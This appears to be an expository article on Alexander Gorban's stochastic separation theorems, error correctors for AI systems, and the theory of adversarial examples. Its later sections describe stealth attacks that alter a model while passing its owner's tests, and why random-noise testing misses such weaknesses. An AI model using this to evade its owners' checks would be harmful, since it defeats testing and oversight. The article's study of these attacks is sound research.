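# Alexander Gorban's view that AI errors are inevitable but correctable

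## What Gorban claimed, and the geometry behind it

Alexander Gorban (1952–2025) was an applied mathematician at the University of Leicester. He held that artificial intelligence systems will always make some errors, but that the geometry of high-dimensional data makes it possible to correct those errors one at a time with little computation and without retraining the system. From 2020 he also argued that the same geometry leaves AI systems open to attack. He worked out nearly all of this with co-authors, chiefly the mathematician Ivan Tyukin. The central mathematical results are the stochastic separation theorems. Roughly, when data vary in many directions at once, a flat boundary can almost always separate one random data point from an enormous number of others.

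Gorban held his chair at Leicester from 2004, according to his International Neural Network Society profile, *Alexander Gorban*. He came to AI from physics and worked on both for decades. DAMDID's *Alexander N. Gorban*, a memorial page from a conference dedicated to him, dates his work on slow processes in physics and chemistry from 1978 and his methods for training neural networks from 1987. He died unexpectedly on 21 September 2025. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) explains how his physics and AI work are linked. Statistical physics can describe a gas by a handful of quantities because, in a system with so many parts, most differences between arrangements become negligible. Gorban and Tyukin argued that data with many dimensions become simpler in much the same way.

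### The claim about errors

The wording changed little over the years. By 2017 Gorban and Tyukin were writing of "unavoidable mistakes" wherever AI is used in the real world. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues wrote in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) that AI systems "will make errors in the future, from time to time", and traced the mistakes to uncertainty in the data. In *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2018), Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues expected mistakes from any data-driven system "regardless of how well an AI system is trained", and counted misrepresented data and inaccurate training among the causes. Gorban, Grechuk, Mirkes and colleagues put the claim in italics in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021): "all AI systems sometimes make errors and will make errors in the future".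 Their list of causes also includes software faults, unexpected human behaviour and unintended uses.

Gorban's premise that AI errors are inevitable comes from experience, and none of these papers proves it. Gorban and colleagues cited, as an example, reports that 98% of the matches from the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system and 91% of those from South Wales Police were false, and noted that statisticians had disputed both figures. The theorems are about separating an error, once it has happened, from the cases the system handled correctly.

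The premise is also somewhat wider than the reasons for it. Noisy data explain why a system that learns from measurements will sometimes go wrong, but not why every AI system must, including one that works on a problem with exact rules and no measurement. A later paper from the same group, *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024), more carefully calls errors "inherent in the majority of AI systems" built from empirical data. Gorban did not adopt this as his standard wording. In *Data dimensionality and Stochastic separation theorems*, for his lecture at Skoltech, a Moscow research university, on 17 May 2024, he reused the "from time to time" sentence of 2018 unchanged. A Russian poster by Gorban, Tyukin and Stasenko from the same year, *Технология коррекции ошибок систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Technology for correcting the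 errors of AI systems"), went further and called the errors "неожиданные и неизбежные" (unexpected and inevitable).

The only large addition to the position came in 2020. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin, 2020) stated that the ability to correct an AI system also opens up the possibility of attacking it. The paper connected this to Gorban and Tyukin's 2018 description of the blessing and the curse of dimensionality as "two sides of the same coin". The curse is Richard Bellman's 1957 name for the difficulties that arise as the number of variables grows. The blessing is the opposite effect, where extra dimensions make a problem easier. In 2018, Gorban and Tyukin used the curse to refer to a search problem. Random points in high dimension all lie at nearly the same distance from any chosen point, so a search for the most similar one achieves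 little. By 2020 the curse included vulnerability to attack. The 2024 poster makes the same link, stating that high-dimensional systems which allow correction are vulnerable to stealth attacks. These are small changes to a system that alter its answer on one chosen input and leave its answers on the owner's test data unchanged.

### Points in many dimensions

Grechuk and colleagues represent each situation an AI system meets as a list of numbers that combines the system's inputs, internal signals and outputs. These numbers serve as coordinates, so each situation is a point in a feature space with one axis for each number. For example, a photograph that the system mislabelled is one point, and the photographs it labelled correctly form a cloud of other points.

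The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of directions in which the data really vary, and it is often far below the number of recorded attributes. For example, points along a straight line are one-dimensional, even if each has a thousand coordinates.

When the intrinsic dimension is high, random points tend to gather in thin layers, which mathematicians call concentration of measure. The simplest example is a ball. Reducing its radius by a tenth multiplies its volume by 0.9 once for each dimension. In three dimensions the smaller ball keeps 73% of the volume, but in a hundred dimensions it keeps only about 0.003%, so almost every point picked at random from the full ball lies close to its surface. Two random directions in high dimension are also nearly always close to perpendicular. An inequality given by Gorban and Tyukin implies that in 1,000 dimensions the cosine of the angle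 between them lies between −0.1 and 0.1 with a probability of at least 98.6%.

Physicists used these facts long before anyone applied them to data. In a gas with a fixed total energy, the velocities of all the molecules together define a single point on a sphere of very high dimension. One coordinate of a random point on that sphere follows a narrow bell curve, which is Maxwell's distribution for velocity in one direction.

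These two facts suggest why a flat boundary might isolate a point so easily. Suppose x lies near the surface and the other points lie nearly perpendicular to it, as seen from the centre. Then none of them lies far from the centre in the direction of x, so a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction can be placed between the centre and x with only x on its far side.

David Donoho and Jared Tanner had proved a version of this in 2009 for normally distributed data, and counted it among three "surprises" of high dimension. Gorban and colleagues call their 2016 contribution the fourth surprise, which is that the Fisher discriminant is enough. This classical rule separates two groups of points by a flat boundary, and an explicit formula gives the boundary directly, so one does not have to search for it. A support vector machine, a standard method for finding the best flat boundary, can in the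 worst case need a number of operations that grows as the cube of the number of data points. For Fisher's rule, the work grows only in proportion to the number of data points, plus the inversion of one matrix whose size depends on the dimension.

### The theorem and its proof

Before using the rule, one shifts the cloud so that its mean sits at the origin and rescales it so that it spreads equally in every direction, a step that statisticians call whitening. The Fisher boundary for a single point x is then perpendicular to the line from the origin to x. Grechuk and colleagues call x Fisher separable from a set Y, with threshold α, if

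α(x, x) > (x, y) for every point y in Y,

where (x, y) is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Dividing both sides by the length of x gives a picture of the condition: measured along the direction of x, no point of Y gets as far as the fraction α of the way to x. With α = 0.8, the last fifth of the way is empty.

Their Theorem 1, which goes back to the 2018 paper by Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, is the prototype for most of the later ones. Let Y be any finite set of points in the ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Pick x at random from the same ball, under a distribution whose density everywhere stays below C/rⁿ times the uniform density. Here α is greater than 1/2 and at most 1, r lies between 1/(2α) and 1, and C is a positive constant that does not change with n. Then for any δ between 0 and 1, x is Fisher separable from Y with probability greater than 1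 − δ, as long as the number of points in Y is below

δ(2rα)ⁿ / C.

Since 2rα is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the dimension.

The proof takes only a few lines. Fix one stored point y and look for the positions of x at which separation fails, that is, where α(x, x) ≤ (x, y). Completing the square turns this inequality into

|x − y/(2α)| ≤ |y|/(2α),

which describes a ball with its centre at y/(2α) and the origin on its surface. Because y lies within distance 1 of the origin, the radius of this excluded ball is at most 1/(2α), and its volume is at most (1/(2α))ⁿ of the volume of the unit ball. Multiplying that share by the greatest density the theorem allows gives an upper limit of C/(2rα)ⁿ on the probability that x falls inside. Each point of Y excludes one ball of this kind. The probability that x falls into at least one of them is therefore no more than the number of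 points in Y times C/(2rα)ⁿ, and that product is below δ whenever Y is smaller than the limit in the theorem.

Grechuk and colleagues work an example with α = 0.8, r = 0.75, C = 1 and δ = 0.01, which means a 99% chance of separation. Then 2rα is 1.2, and the limit on the number of points in Y is 0.01 × 1.2ⁿ. In dimension 100, an excluded ball has a radius of at most 0.625 and fills less than one part in 10²⁰ of the unit ball. The density of x may be up to 3.1 × 10¹² times the uniform density, so the probability that x lands in a given excluded ball can be much larger than the ball's share of the volume, but it cannot exceed about 1 in 83 million. At that maximum, it takes 828,180 stored points to use up the 1% allowed for failure.

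In dimension 10, the same calculation gives no guarantee for even one point. One excluded ball may hold up to 16% of the probability, far over the allowance, and the formula gives a limit of 0.06 points. Even if x came from the uniform distribution, the argument in the proof would cover just one stored point. With the original settings, the guarantee first covers one point in dimension 26, and the number of points it covers then roughly doubles with every four added dimensions.

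| Dimension | How far the density may exceed the uniform one | Stored points from which one random point separates | Random points that all separate from one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.7 times | none | none |
| 50 | 1.7 million times | 91 | 9 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10¹² times | 828,180 | 910 |
| 200 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ times | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 8.2 million |
| 500 | 2.9 × 10⁶² times | 3.9 × 10³⁷ | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ |

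The last column comes from a corollary that requires every point to separate from every other, which is much stronger because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. All these figures are guarantees for the worst case the assumptions allow, and Grechuk and colleagues call them "far from being optimal". Separation may well succeed in dimension 10 for particular data, but Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee it.

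The theorem assumes randomness only in x. Y can be any set, even one chosen deliberately, and its points need not be independent or come from the same distribution. This is a strength, because most machine learning theory assumes independent data from a single fixed distribution, and data from systems in use rarely meet that assumption. In Gorban's intended use, x is the error, so the 99% figure holds only if errors occur as if drawn at random from a distribution that meets the density condition.

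### What the data must be like

Two informal conditions underlie all the separation theorems. The distribution must not have heavy tails, so points very far from the centre must be extremely rare, and no region of small volume may hold a large share of the probability. Theorem 1 assumes that every point lies inside the unit ball, which satisfies the first condition, and that the density has an upper bound, which satisfies the second.

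The proof shows how separation could fail otherwise. The ball that a stored point excludes grows with that point's distance from the origin, so a few very distant points could exclude most of the region where x is likely to fall. A dense clump is a problem because even a tiny excluded ball may contain it, and x would then often land in that ball. The tails need not vanish, however. For log-concave distributions, a broad class whose tails shrink at least exponentially, Grechuk and colleagues prove that separation still works, but the number of points it covers grows with the exponential of √n rather than the exponential of n, as in Theorem 1. They also show that this growth rate can't be improved much for the class as a whole.

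The guarantee depends heavily on how much one knows about the distribution. In 100 dimensions, with α = 1 and a 99% chance that all the points separate from one another, it covers more than a billion points if they are drawn independently from the uniform distribution in a cube. If one knows only that the coordinates are independent, stay within the same range and have the same variance, the general formula covers five.

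High dimension alone is not sufficient either. Grechuk and colleagues give a counterexample in which y is a random corner of a cube, and x is chosen from the corners of the half-sized cube that has the large cube's centre and y as opposite corners. Measured from the centre, every coordinate of x is either zero or equal to the matching coordinate of y, so (x, x) equals (x, y). With α = 1, separation fails every time, in any number of dimensions, because x depends so closely on y.

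The second condition is also why the formula depends on the data's intrinsic dimension rather than the number of attributes. If data lie along a line in a thousand-dimensional space, all of their probability is in a set with no volume, so no cap on the density can hold, and it would be a mistake to use n = 1,000 in the formula. Grechuk and colleagues therefore require the intrinsic dimension to be much greater than the logarithm of the number of data points. This is less demanding than it may sound, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

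There are many competing ways to measure intrinsic dimension. In 2018 Gorban and colleagues proposed one based on separability. For each point in a real dataset, they computed the probability that Fisher's rule fails to separate a randomly chosen second point from it. They then compared the mean and variance of these probabilities with the values for uniform distributions in balls and on spheres of known dimension, and took the dimension of the best-matching ball or sphere as the dimension of the data. This estimate has to be computed from the data and cannot be known beforehand from the list of attributes. It also depends on the theorem behind it, so if the exponent in the separation bound is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated dimension is too.

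## How an error is corrected without retraining

Theorem 1 shows that a flat boundary can nearly always separate an error from the cases that a system handled correctly. Gorban and his co-authors use this to repair errors by adding a corrector, a small device that recognises situations like a known error and replaces the system's decision there. They meant it for what they called legacy AI systems, which are already in use and cost too much to retrain for every mistake. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* lists the drawbacks of retraining: it takes the full set of original training data and a lot of computation for each error, it may introduce new errors, and nobody can tell in advance how likely it is to damage existing skills. A corrector leaves the original system unchanged, so the owner can always remove it.

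### Building a corrector

An error has to be identified before it can be corrected, and the theory assumes this has already happened. A human inspector or another AI system may label the decision as an error, or its real-world consequences may show that it was one.

The engineer then represents each case as a vector in the feature space, which does not have to include all of the system's signals. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) used only 4,096 numbers from one of the last layers of an image network.

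The engineer next centres and whitens the data. After subtracting the mean, the engineer uses principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the correct cases vary most. The engineer drops the other directions, which have almost no variation and would make the later steps numerically unstable, then divides the coordinate along each remaining direction by its standard deviation so that the correct cases are equally spread in every direction.

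For example, suppose one signal has a standard deviation of 100 and another has one of 0.1, and the error lies 100 above the mean in the first and 1 above it in the second. In raw units the first signal dominates, so a boundary through the error, perpendicular to the line joining it to the mean, would put about one correct case in six on the error's side if the signals follow a bell curve. After whitening, the error lies 1 unit from the mean in the first signal and 10 in the second, so the boundary depends almost entirely on the second signal, where the error is unusual.

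The Fisher discriminant does the whitening and finds the boundary in one formula. Let m be the mean of the correct cases, x the error, and S the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The engineer computes

w = S⁻¹(x − m),

and the corrector flags a new case z whenever

(w, z − m) ≥ α(w, x − m).

In centred and whitened coordinates, w is x, and the rule becomes (x, z) ≥ α(x, x), the opposite of the separability condition in Theorem 1. Gorban and Burton's group chose α = 1 in 2016, which puts the boundary through the error. Lowering α moves the boundary towards the centre, so the corrector catches more cases that resemble the error but is also more likely to catch correct ones.

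The last step is to replace the decision on the error's side. For a false alarm this is easy, because the corrector only has to cancel the alarm. A classifier with ten labels is harder to correct, because knowing that one label is wrong does not identify which of the other nine is right. The corrector then needs a second, task-specific rule to choose the replacement label, but the theory covers only flagging errors.

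In their 2018 paper on linear discriminants, Gorban and colleagues listed four requirements for an ideal corrector. It should be simple, leave existing skills undamaged, learn quickly without iteration, and allow new corrections without destroying earlier ones. The 2024 poster by Gorban and colleagues repeats the list almost unchanged. Fisher's formula makes quick learning possible, and the separation theorems are meant to protect existing skills. To preserve earlier corrections, the engineer treats the system and its first corrector together as a new legacy system and attaches the next corrector to that, forming a cascade. The 2016 list also required that the elements of a corrector be able to generalise, but the later lists omit this.

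### Tests on pedestrians and faces

In the 2016 experiments, Gorban and colleagues trained VGG-11, a convolutional network (a standard type of image classifier), to detect pedestrians. They used 114,000 images with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. The network classified all its training images correctly but still raised false alarms on new ones.

The team picked 25 false alarms at random and built a separate corrector for each. Without whitening, the correctors removed the false alarms but also rejected an average of 2.1% of the 114,000 training pedestrians, or about 2,400 images. With Fisher's formula, every corrector removed its false alarm and kept all 114,000 pedestrians, with either 50 or 2,000 principal components.

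Separating 25 false alarms at once with a single boundary was harder. It never worked perfectly with 50 components, but consistently did with more than 87. According to the paper, the boundary for a group lies closer to the centre of the cloud than any of the individual errors, so more correct cases can fall beyond it, but extra dimensions make up for this.

These results concern pedestrians that the team had used to build the correctors. Video gave a harder test, because its pedestrians were new. On footage that the team shot in Nottingham, with 2,896 correct detections and 189 false alarms, a Fisher corrector built on a single false alarm did no harm, but the number of lost pedestrians rose gradually as the team added more false alarms. A support vector machine removed 13 false alarms at no cost. On two public videos, for each of which the team trained a new support vector machine, the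 results differed widely:

| Video | False alarms before | False alarms after | Pedestrians detected before | Pedestrians detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
| ETH Linthescher | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

On the second video, the corrector rejected 13 correct detections of pedestrians for every false alarm it removed, which would be a bad trade-off in a car's braking system.

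In their 2018 paper, Gorban and colleagues tested the geometry on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people, without correcting any system. They used FaceNet, a network that places similar faces close together, to turn each photograph into 128 numbers. After they dropped the minor components, 57 dimensions remained. If the data filled a ball in those 57 dimensions evenly, Theorem 1 with α = 0.8 would allow more than four billion stored points at a 99% chance of separation. In the real data, 31% of the photographs could not be separated from the rest at that threshold. The share fell to 5.7% at α = 0.9, and only ten photographs failed at α = 0.99.

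After the team scaled all the vectors to the same length, the photographs separated about as well as random points on a sphere in 14 to 16 dimensions. Counting only failures to separate photographs of different people raised the figure to between 19 and 27, still less than half of the 57 retained components. Using 57 in the theorem would therefore have enormously overestimated its guarantee. Among the last inseparable photographs, the team also found two pairs of identical images with different names, which were labelling mistakes in the database.

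### When errors accumulate

A cascade with one corrector for every error soon becomes unwieldy. In *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin (2018) advised collecting errors, sorting them into clusters and building one corrector per cluster. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) developed this idea into a multi-corrector. A dispatcher compares each new case with the clusters of known errors and passes it to the corrector for the best-matching cluster. That corrector decides whether to intervene. When someone reports a new error, the dispatcher updates its clusters and assigns the error to one corrector, which learns it by the explicit formula.

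Clusters violate the assumption of Theorem 1 that no small region holds a large share of the probability, so the 2021 paper proves new theorems for them. The simplest one encloses each cluster in a ball of radius R and asks whether a flat boundary can separate one ball, with a randomly placed centre, from all the others. It counts clusters instead of points, so a cluster may hold any number of cases. The limit on the number of clusters is

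(δ/C)(r/ξ)ⁿ, where ξ = 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α),

and r must be larger than ξ. Giving the points some width is expensive. In 100 dimensions, with α and r both at 0.9, C = 1 and a 99% chance of success, the formula allows about 9 × 10¹⁸ single points but only about 92,000 balls of radius 0.1.

The team tried multi-correctors on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a small convolutional network on the nine classes other than trucks. Training took about ten hours on a laptop, and the network reached 84% accuracy on its training images and 73% on test images. They then added trucks as a tenth class without retraining. With 20 principal components and ten clusters, the calculation took 1.32 seconds. Adding more clusters helped little, and with 300 clusters in 300 dimensions performance fell sharply, because each boundary was then based on only about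 170 images.

Theorem 1 doesn't explain the success in 20 dimensions. Even for evenly spread data, it would cover only 121 stored points, but the training set had 50,000 images. The paper suggests that the data's cluster structure explains the success, since the newer theorems depend on the number of clusters. This is plausible, but the team did not measure the clusters' widths or check that they met the theorems' conditions.

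Accumulated patches also need maintenance. Software engineers call the future work that quick fixes create "technical debt", and a cascade of correctors creates a lot of it. Each corrector depends on the system that the earlier ones produced, so an engineer who changes an early corrector may have to recalculate all those after it.

Gorban and colleagues proposed clearing a backlog of corrections by "interiorisation", mainly to restore the regular high-dimensional structure of the data, on which further corrections depend. The system with its correctors becomes a teacher, and the same system without them becomes a student. The teacher labels real and simulated cases, and the student trains on them until it has absorbed the corrections, provided that it has enough capacity. This is a form of retraining, so the full scheme makes retraining less frequent but does not eliminate it. Gorban and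 his co-authors expected interiorisation to be much simpler than the original training.

### Cases the corrector has not seen

Theorem 1 covers one known error and a fixed set of correct cases. The owner of a system also needs the corrector to catch similar errors in the future and leave correct cases outside that set unchanged.

The theorem gives some reason to expect that a correction will leave correctly handled cases unchanged. Its set Y may include future cases as well as stored ones, but the error must then be random relative to those future cases. This assumption is doubtful where it matters most, because a system often fails on inputs that closely resemble ones it gets right.

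The near-perpendicularity that keeps correct cases outside the boundary around one error also keeps unrelated errors outside it. A corrector generalises to other errors only if errors resemble one another more than they resemble correct cases, and none of the separation theorems shows that they do.

At α = 0.8, 4,058 photographs in the face database failed to separate from the rest, but only 55 of them failed to separate from a photograph of someone else. The boundary around a face therefore took in other pictures of the same person and very few of other people, which Gorban and colleagues counted as generalisation. However, FaceNet's designers trained it to group pictures by person, while ordinary classifiers are not trained to group their own mistakes, so corrections to their errors may not generalise in the same way.

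In the pedestrian tests, the Fisher correctors removed considerably more false alarms than the team had used to build them. But the additional false alarms came from the same video, and neighbouring frames often show the same lamp post or shop window, so the result is weak evidence of how the correctors would handle errors on another street.

In the most direct test, the team built a multi-corrector from the CIFAR-10 network's right and wrong answers on training images, this time clustering the right answers, and used it to predict mistakes on test images. It flagged about 70% of the wrong answers and let through about 70% of the right ones. Since the network was right on 73% of 9,000 test images, the corrector flagged roughly 1,700 errors and nearly 2,000 correct answers. Replacing every flagged answer would damage the network's existing skills, violating the second requirement. *High-dimensional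 separability for one- and few-shot learning* recommends multi-correctors mainly for adding new classes and does not present them as a substitute for deeper retraining.

### Guarantees and abstention

*Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, including Gorban, 2024) addresses this problem by bounding the probability of errors in the corrected system. The corrector can also abstain by rejecting a doubtful decision without supplying a new one, and the owner can then pass the case to a person or another model.

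An earlier paper by the same nine people, *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, describes how to build a corrector. For each label the classifier can produce, the engineer collects cases where it gave that label and divides them into right and wrong decisions. A scoring formula gives each case a number, ideally higher for right decisions. The engineer sets a threshold so that a chosen share Δ of the known wrong decisions scores at or below it. The corrector then rejects any new decision that scores at or below the threshold.

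The bounds rest on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the distribution of scores in a sample is likely to stray from the true distribution, whatever that may be. With M known wrong decisions, the corrector rejects a new wrong one with a probability of at least

(Δ − ε)(1 − 2 exp(−2Mε²))

for any ε between 0 and Δ, and the engineer picks the ε that gives the highest value. For Δ = 0.9, a hundred labelled errors guarantee a rejection rate of about 73%, and a thousand guarantee about 84%. A matching formula bounds the probability that the corrector accepts a right decision. That bound depends on how much the scores of right and wrong decisions overlap, so it may turn out to be very weak.

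The guarantee does not require high dimension or a limit on density, but it has two other assumptions. The labelled cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, and nobody may have used them to build the classifier, choose its features or design the scoring formula. The first assumption is a large concession, because Theorem 1 did not need it for the stored cases, and the 2021 paper had listed the lack of such samples in the real world among the main problems with AI errors. The bounds in Tyukin and colleagues' article still hold if the frequency of each class changes. If the cases within a class change, the owner can update or replace its corrector.

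The earlier paper tested the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery in five classes. Labelled data were so scarce that the team used the same cases to compute the scoring formula and to set the thresholds, which violated the second assumption. On the test images, the share of errors wrongly accepted stayed within the bound for three classes and exceeded it for two. In one, the corrector accepted 58% of the wrong decisions against a limit of 39%, and in the other 73% against 46%. The paper attributes this to the small number of errors in those two classes, 12 and 15. Reusing the data could also have caused it, and the two causes can't be separated using this test.

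The corrector rejected 730 of the 887 test decisions. Of the 157 it accepted, 69% were right, compared with about 42% for the classifier alone. But it accepted only 108 of the classifier's roughly 370 correct decisions. This may suit an archaeologist who can look at the rejected pieces, but a system that has to answer every time would gain little.

In their article, Tyukin and colleagues also apply the correctors to the responses of large language models, without retraining or fine-tuning the models. Researchers often flag a language model's wrong answers with linear probes, which are flat boundaries trained on the model's internal signals. A Fisher corrector that used those signals would also be a linear probe. The 2024 bounds could apply to it, but only for questions drawn from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

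## Why the same geometry leaves AI open to attack

A corrector works because a flat boundary can separate one point from a great many others, and an attacker can exploit the same fact. Gorban and his co-authors claimed that a slightly altered input, called an adversarial example, can make a system answer wrongly, and that a small change to the system itself can pass all of its owner's tests. They also claimed that no practical amount of testing can certify that a system is safe from either.

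Tyukin, Higham and Gorban proved theorems about attacks that alter an AI system's inputs and attacks that alter the system itself in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020). Larger groups that included Tyukin and Gorban published a stronger result on altered systems in 2021 and two papers on testing in 2023. Tyukin seems to have been the main spokesman for this side of the work. The programme of Skoltech's *Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* seminar lists him as speaking on all three later papers in May 2024, while Gorban lectured on stochastic separation.

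### Altered inputs

The 2020 theorem on adversarial examples concerns a single class of inputs, such as photographs of cats. It assumes that a share ν of the class lies in a region of the feature space that the system labels correctly, and that this region fits inside a ball of radius r. Within the ball, the density of the class must stay below C times the density of an even spread. Finally, every point on the ball's surface must have a differently labelled point within a distance Δ. If the class makes up a share P of all data, a random input then has an adversarial example within a distance ε + Δ with a probability of at least

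P(ν − C(1 − ε/r)ⁿ).

The proof uses the fact that most points in a high-dimensional ball lie near its surface. A step of length ε takes such a point to the surface, and a further step of length Δ changes its label. With C = 1 and ε equal to a tenth of the radius, the term the formula subtracts from ν is 0.35 in ten dimensions and less than 0.00003 in a hundred.

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban acknowledged two ways to avoid this result. The data may be packed into small regions, which makes C enormous, or the dimension may be low. The assumption about Δ allows a third way. If a wide empty gap surrounds the class and the system puts its boundary in the middle of the gap, Δ is large. The theorem then guarantees only large changes to the input, which would not count as adversarial examples in the usual sense.

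### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, had already proved a result that needs no assumption about where the system's boundary runs. Suppose the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the system gives every point of the sphere a label. Pick a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. The other labels cover at least half, and in high dimension nearly every point of a sphere is a short step away from any region that large. A random member of the class is therefore either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with a probability of at least

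1 − 0.63V exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread.

The guarantee of vulnerability depends on V. In 3,001 dimensions with ε = 0.1, an evenly spread class (V = 1) is almost certain to be vulnerable, but the guarantee no longer holds once V exceeds about 5.2 million, which is a low limit in so many dimensions. If images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, V is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

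Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that enlarging a picture of a handwritten digit by repeating its pixels adds thousands of dimensions without making the digit fundamentally easier to attack. They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of pixel values. The photographs were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. They attributed most of the difference to the complexity of the images and called the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. This fits Gorban's view that the intrinsic dimension matters, rather than the number of recorded attributes.

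In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how much of classifiers' vulnerability on real images can be explained by concentration. Every imperfect classifier gets some region of inputs wrong, and an attacker can succeed on any image close enough to that region. They searched for error regions with as few images as possible nearby. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker could shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, they found a region that held 14% of the images and only 29% when expanded to include everything within the attacker's reach. A leading classifier of the time had a similar ordinary error rate, 13%, but failed on 53% of images under attack. On handwritten digits the gap was much smaller, with 8% of images in the expanded region and an 11% failure rate for the classifier under attack.

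For a classifier with an ordinary error rate of about 5%, the same method gave a figure of roughly 18% for CIFAR-10. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, reduced this to below 7%. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier that withstands such attacks on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images, though they did not build one and it may be very hard to train. Both studies measured distances between pixel values. The 2020 theorem applies in any feature space where its assumptions hold, so the studies do not refute it, but they make it unlikely that concentration is the main reason image classifiers are so easy to fool.

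Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different cause, that networks learn any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people do not notice and that an attacker can easily change. They altered training photographs slightly so that a trained network mistook each one for another class, then relabelled each photograph with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary test photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about the assigned classes. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that other causes could also exist.

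Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found evidence of both kinds. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also affected the copies. If it did not, they classed it as a "bug", a blind spot of one network. Among successful attacks on ordinary networks, the smallest changes often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited predictive patterns. Adversarial training protected well against bugs but broke down once the changes were large enough to alter the predictive patterns. Training can therefore remove part of the vulnerability, which a purely geometric explanation would not predict.

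*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric argument to convolutional networks with random weights, although networks in use have trained weights.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) offers the most useful result for settling the dispute. It proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. This is because the safe points of a class are those at least ε inside its boundary, and trimming a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. The paper also proves a partial converse, that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions that stay well apart.

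Pal and his co-authors call such data "concentrated", meaning packed into a small volume. The term is confusing because concentration of measure concerns evenly spread points. The two sets of theorems are consistent, since the result of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't apply to data packed tightly enough. Pal and colleagues cite human vision, which small changes to an image rarely fool, as a reason to think natural images are packed this way. Their proof doesn't provide a general method for finding the robust classifier.

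The 2020 paper already listed packed data as an exception, so the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than the word "inevitable" suggests. Whether real data fit that exception is still an open question, but the evidence from images suggests that vulnerability to attack is not inevitable in principle. In practice, attacks on trained networks still succeed very often.

### What testing can miss

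An owner who wants to know whether small changes can fool a system might add random noise to its inputs and see whether the answers change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, with Gorban among the co-authors, showed that this test almost never finds the problem. If an input lies at a distance d from a flat boundary, and the noise is a random point in a ball of radius s around the input, the probability that the noise carries it across is at most

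½(1 − d²/s²)^(n/2).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Even a random step ten times as long as the distance to the boundary has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of crossing it, because nearly every random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary. An attacker who steps in the right direction needs to move only the distance to the boundary.

The team then attacked trained networks. For the three smaller datasets, they trained a separate network to tell each pair of classes apart. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two existing networks. They tried up to 2,000 random perturbations at each noise level on images they had already attacked successfully. The table gives noise levels as multiples of the size of the smallest successful attack on the same image.

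| Test images | Open to attack | Noise succeeds at 2 times | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

These results support the main claim, but not the formula for a flat boundary. Under that formula, 2,000 attempts with noise ten times the size of the attack, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of success, should expose at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the measured figure is 41%. Either the real boundaries curve a great deal at that distance, or the attack method had missed a nearer part of them. Noise that large also makes many pictures hard for a person to recognise.

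Sutton and colleagues traced the effect to the margin, the gap that a good classifier leaves between its decision boundary and the data. In their model with no margin, random noise changes the answer at a roughly constant rate however high the dimension, so a tester would soon notice. With any fixed margin, the rate falls exponentially as the dimension grows, so a property that engineers normally want in a classifier can hide its weakness. Training on noisy images barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and considerably lowered their accuracy.

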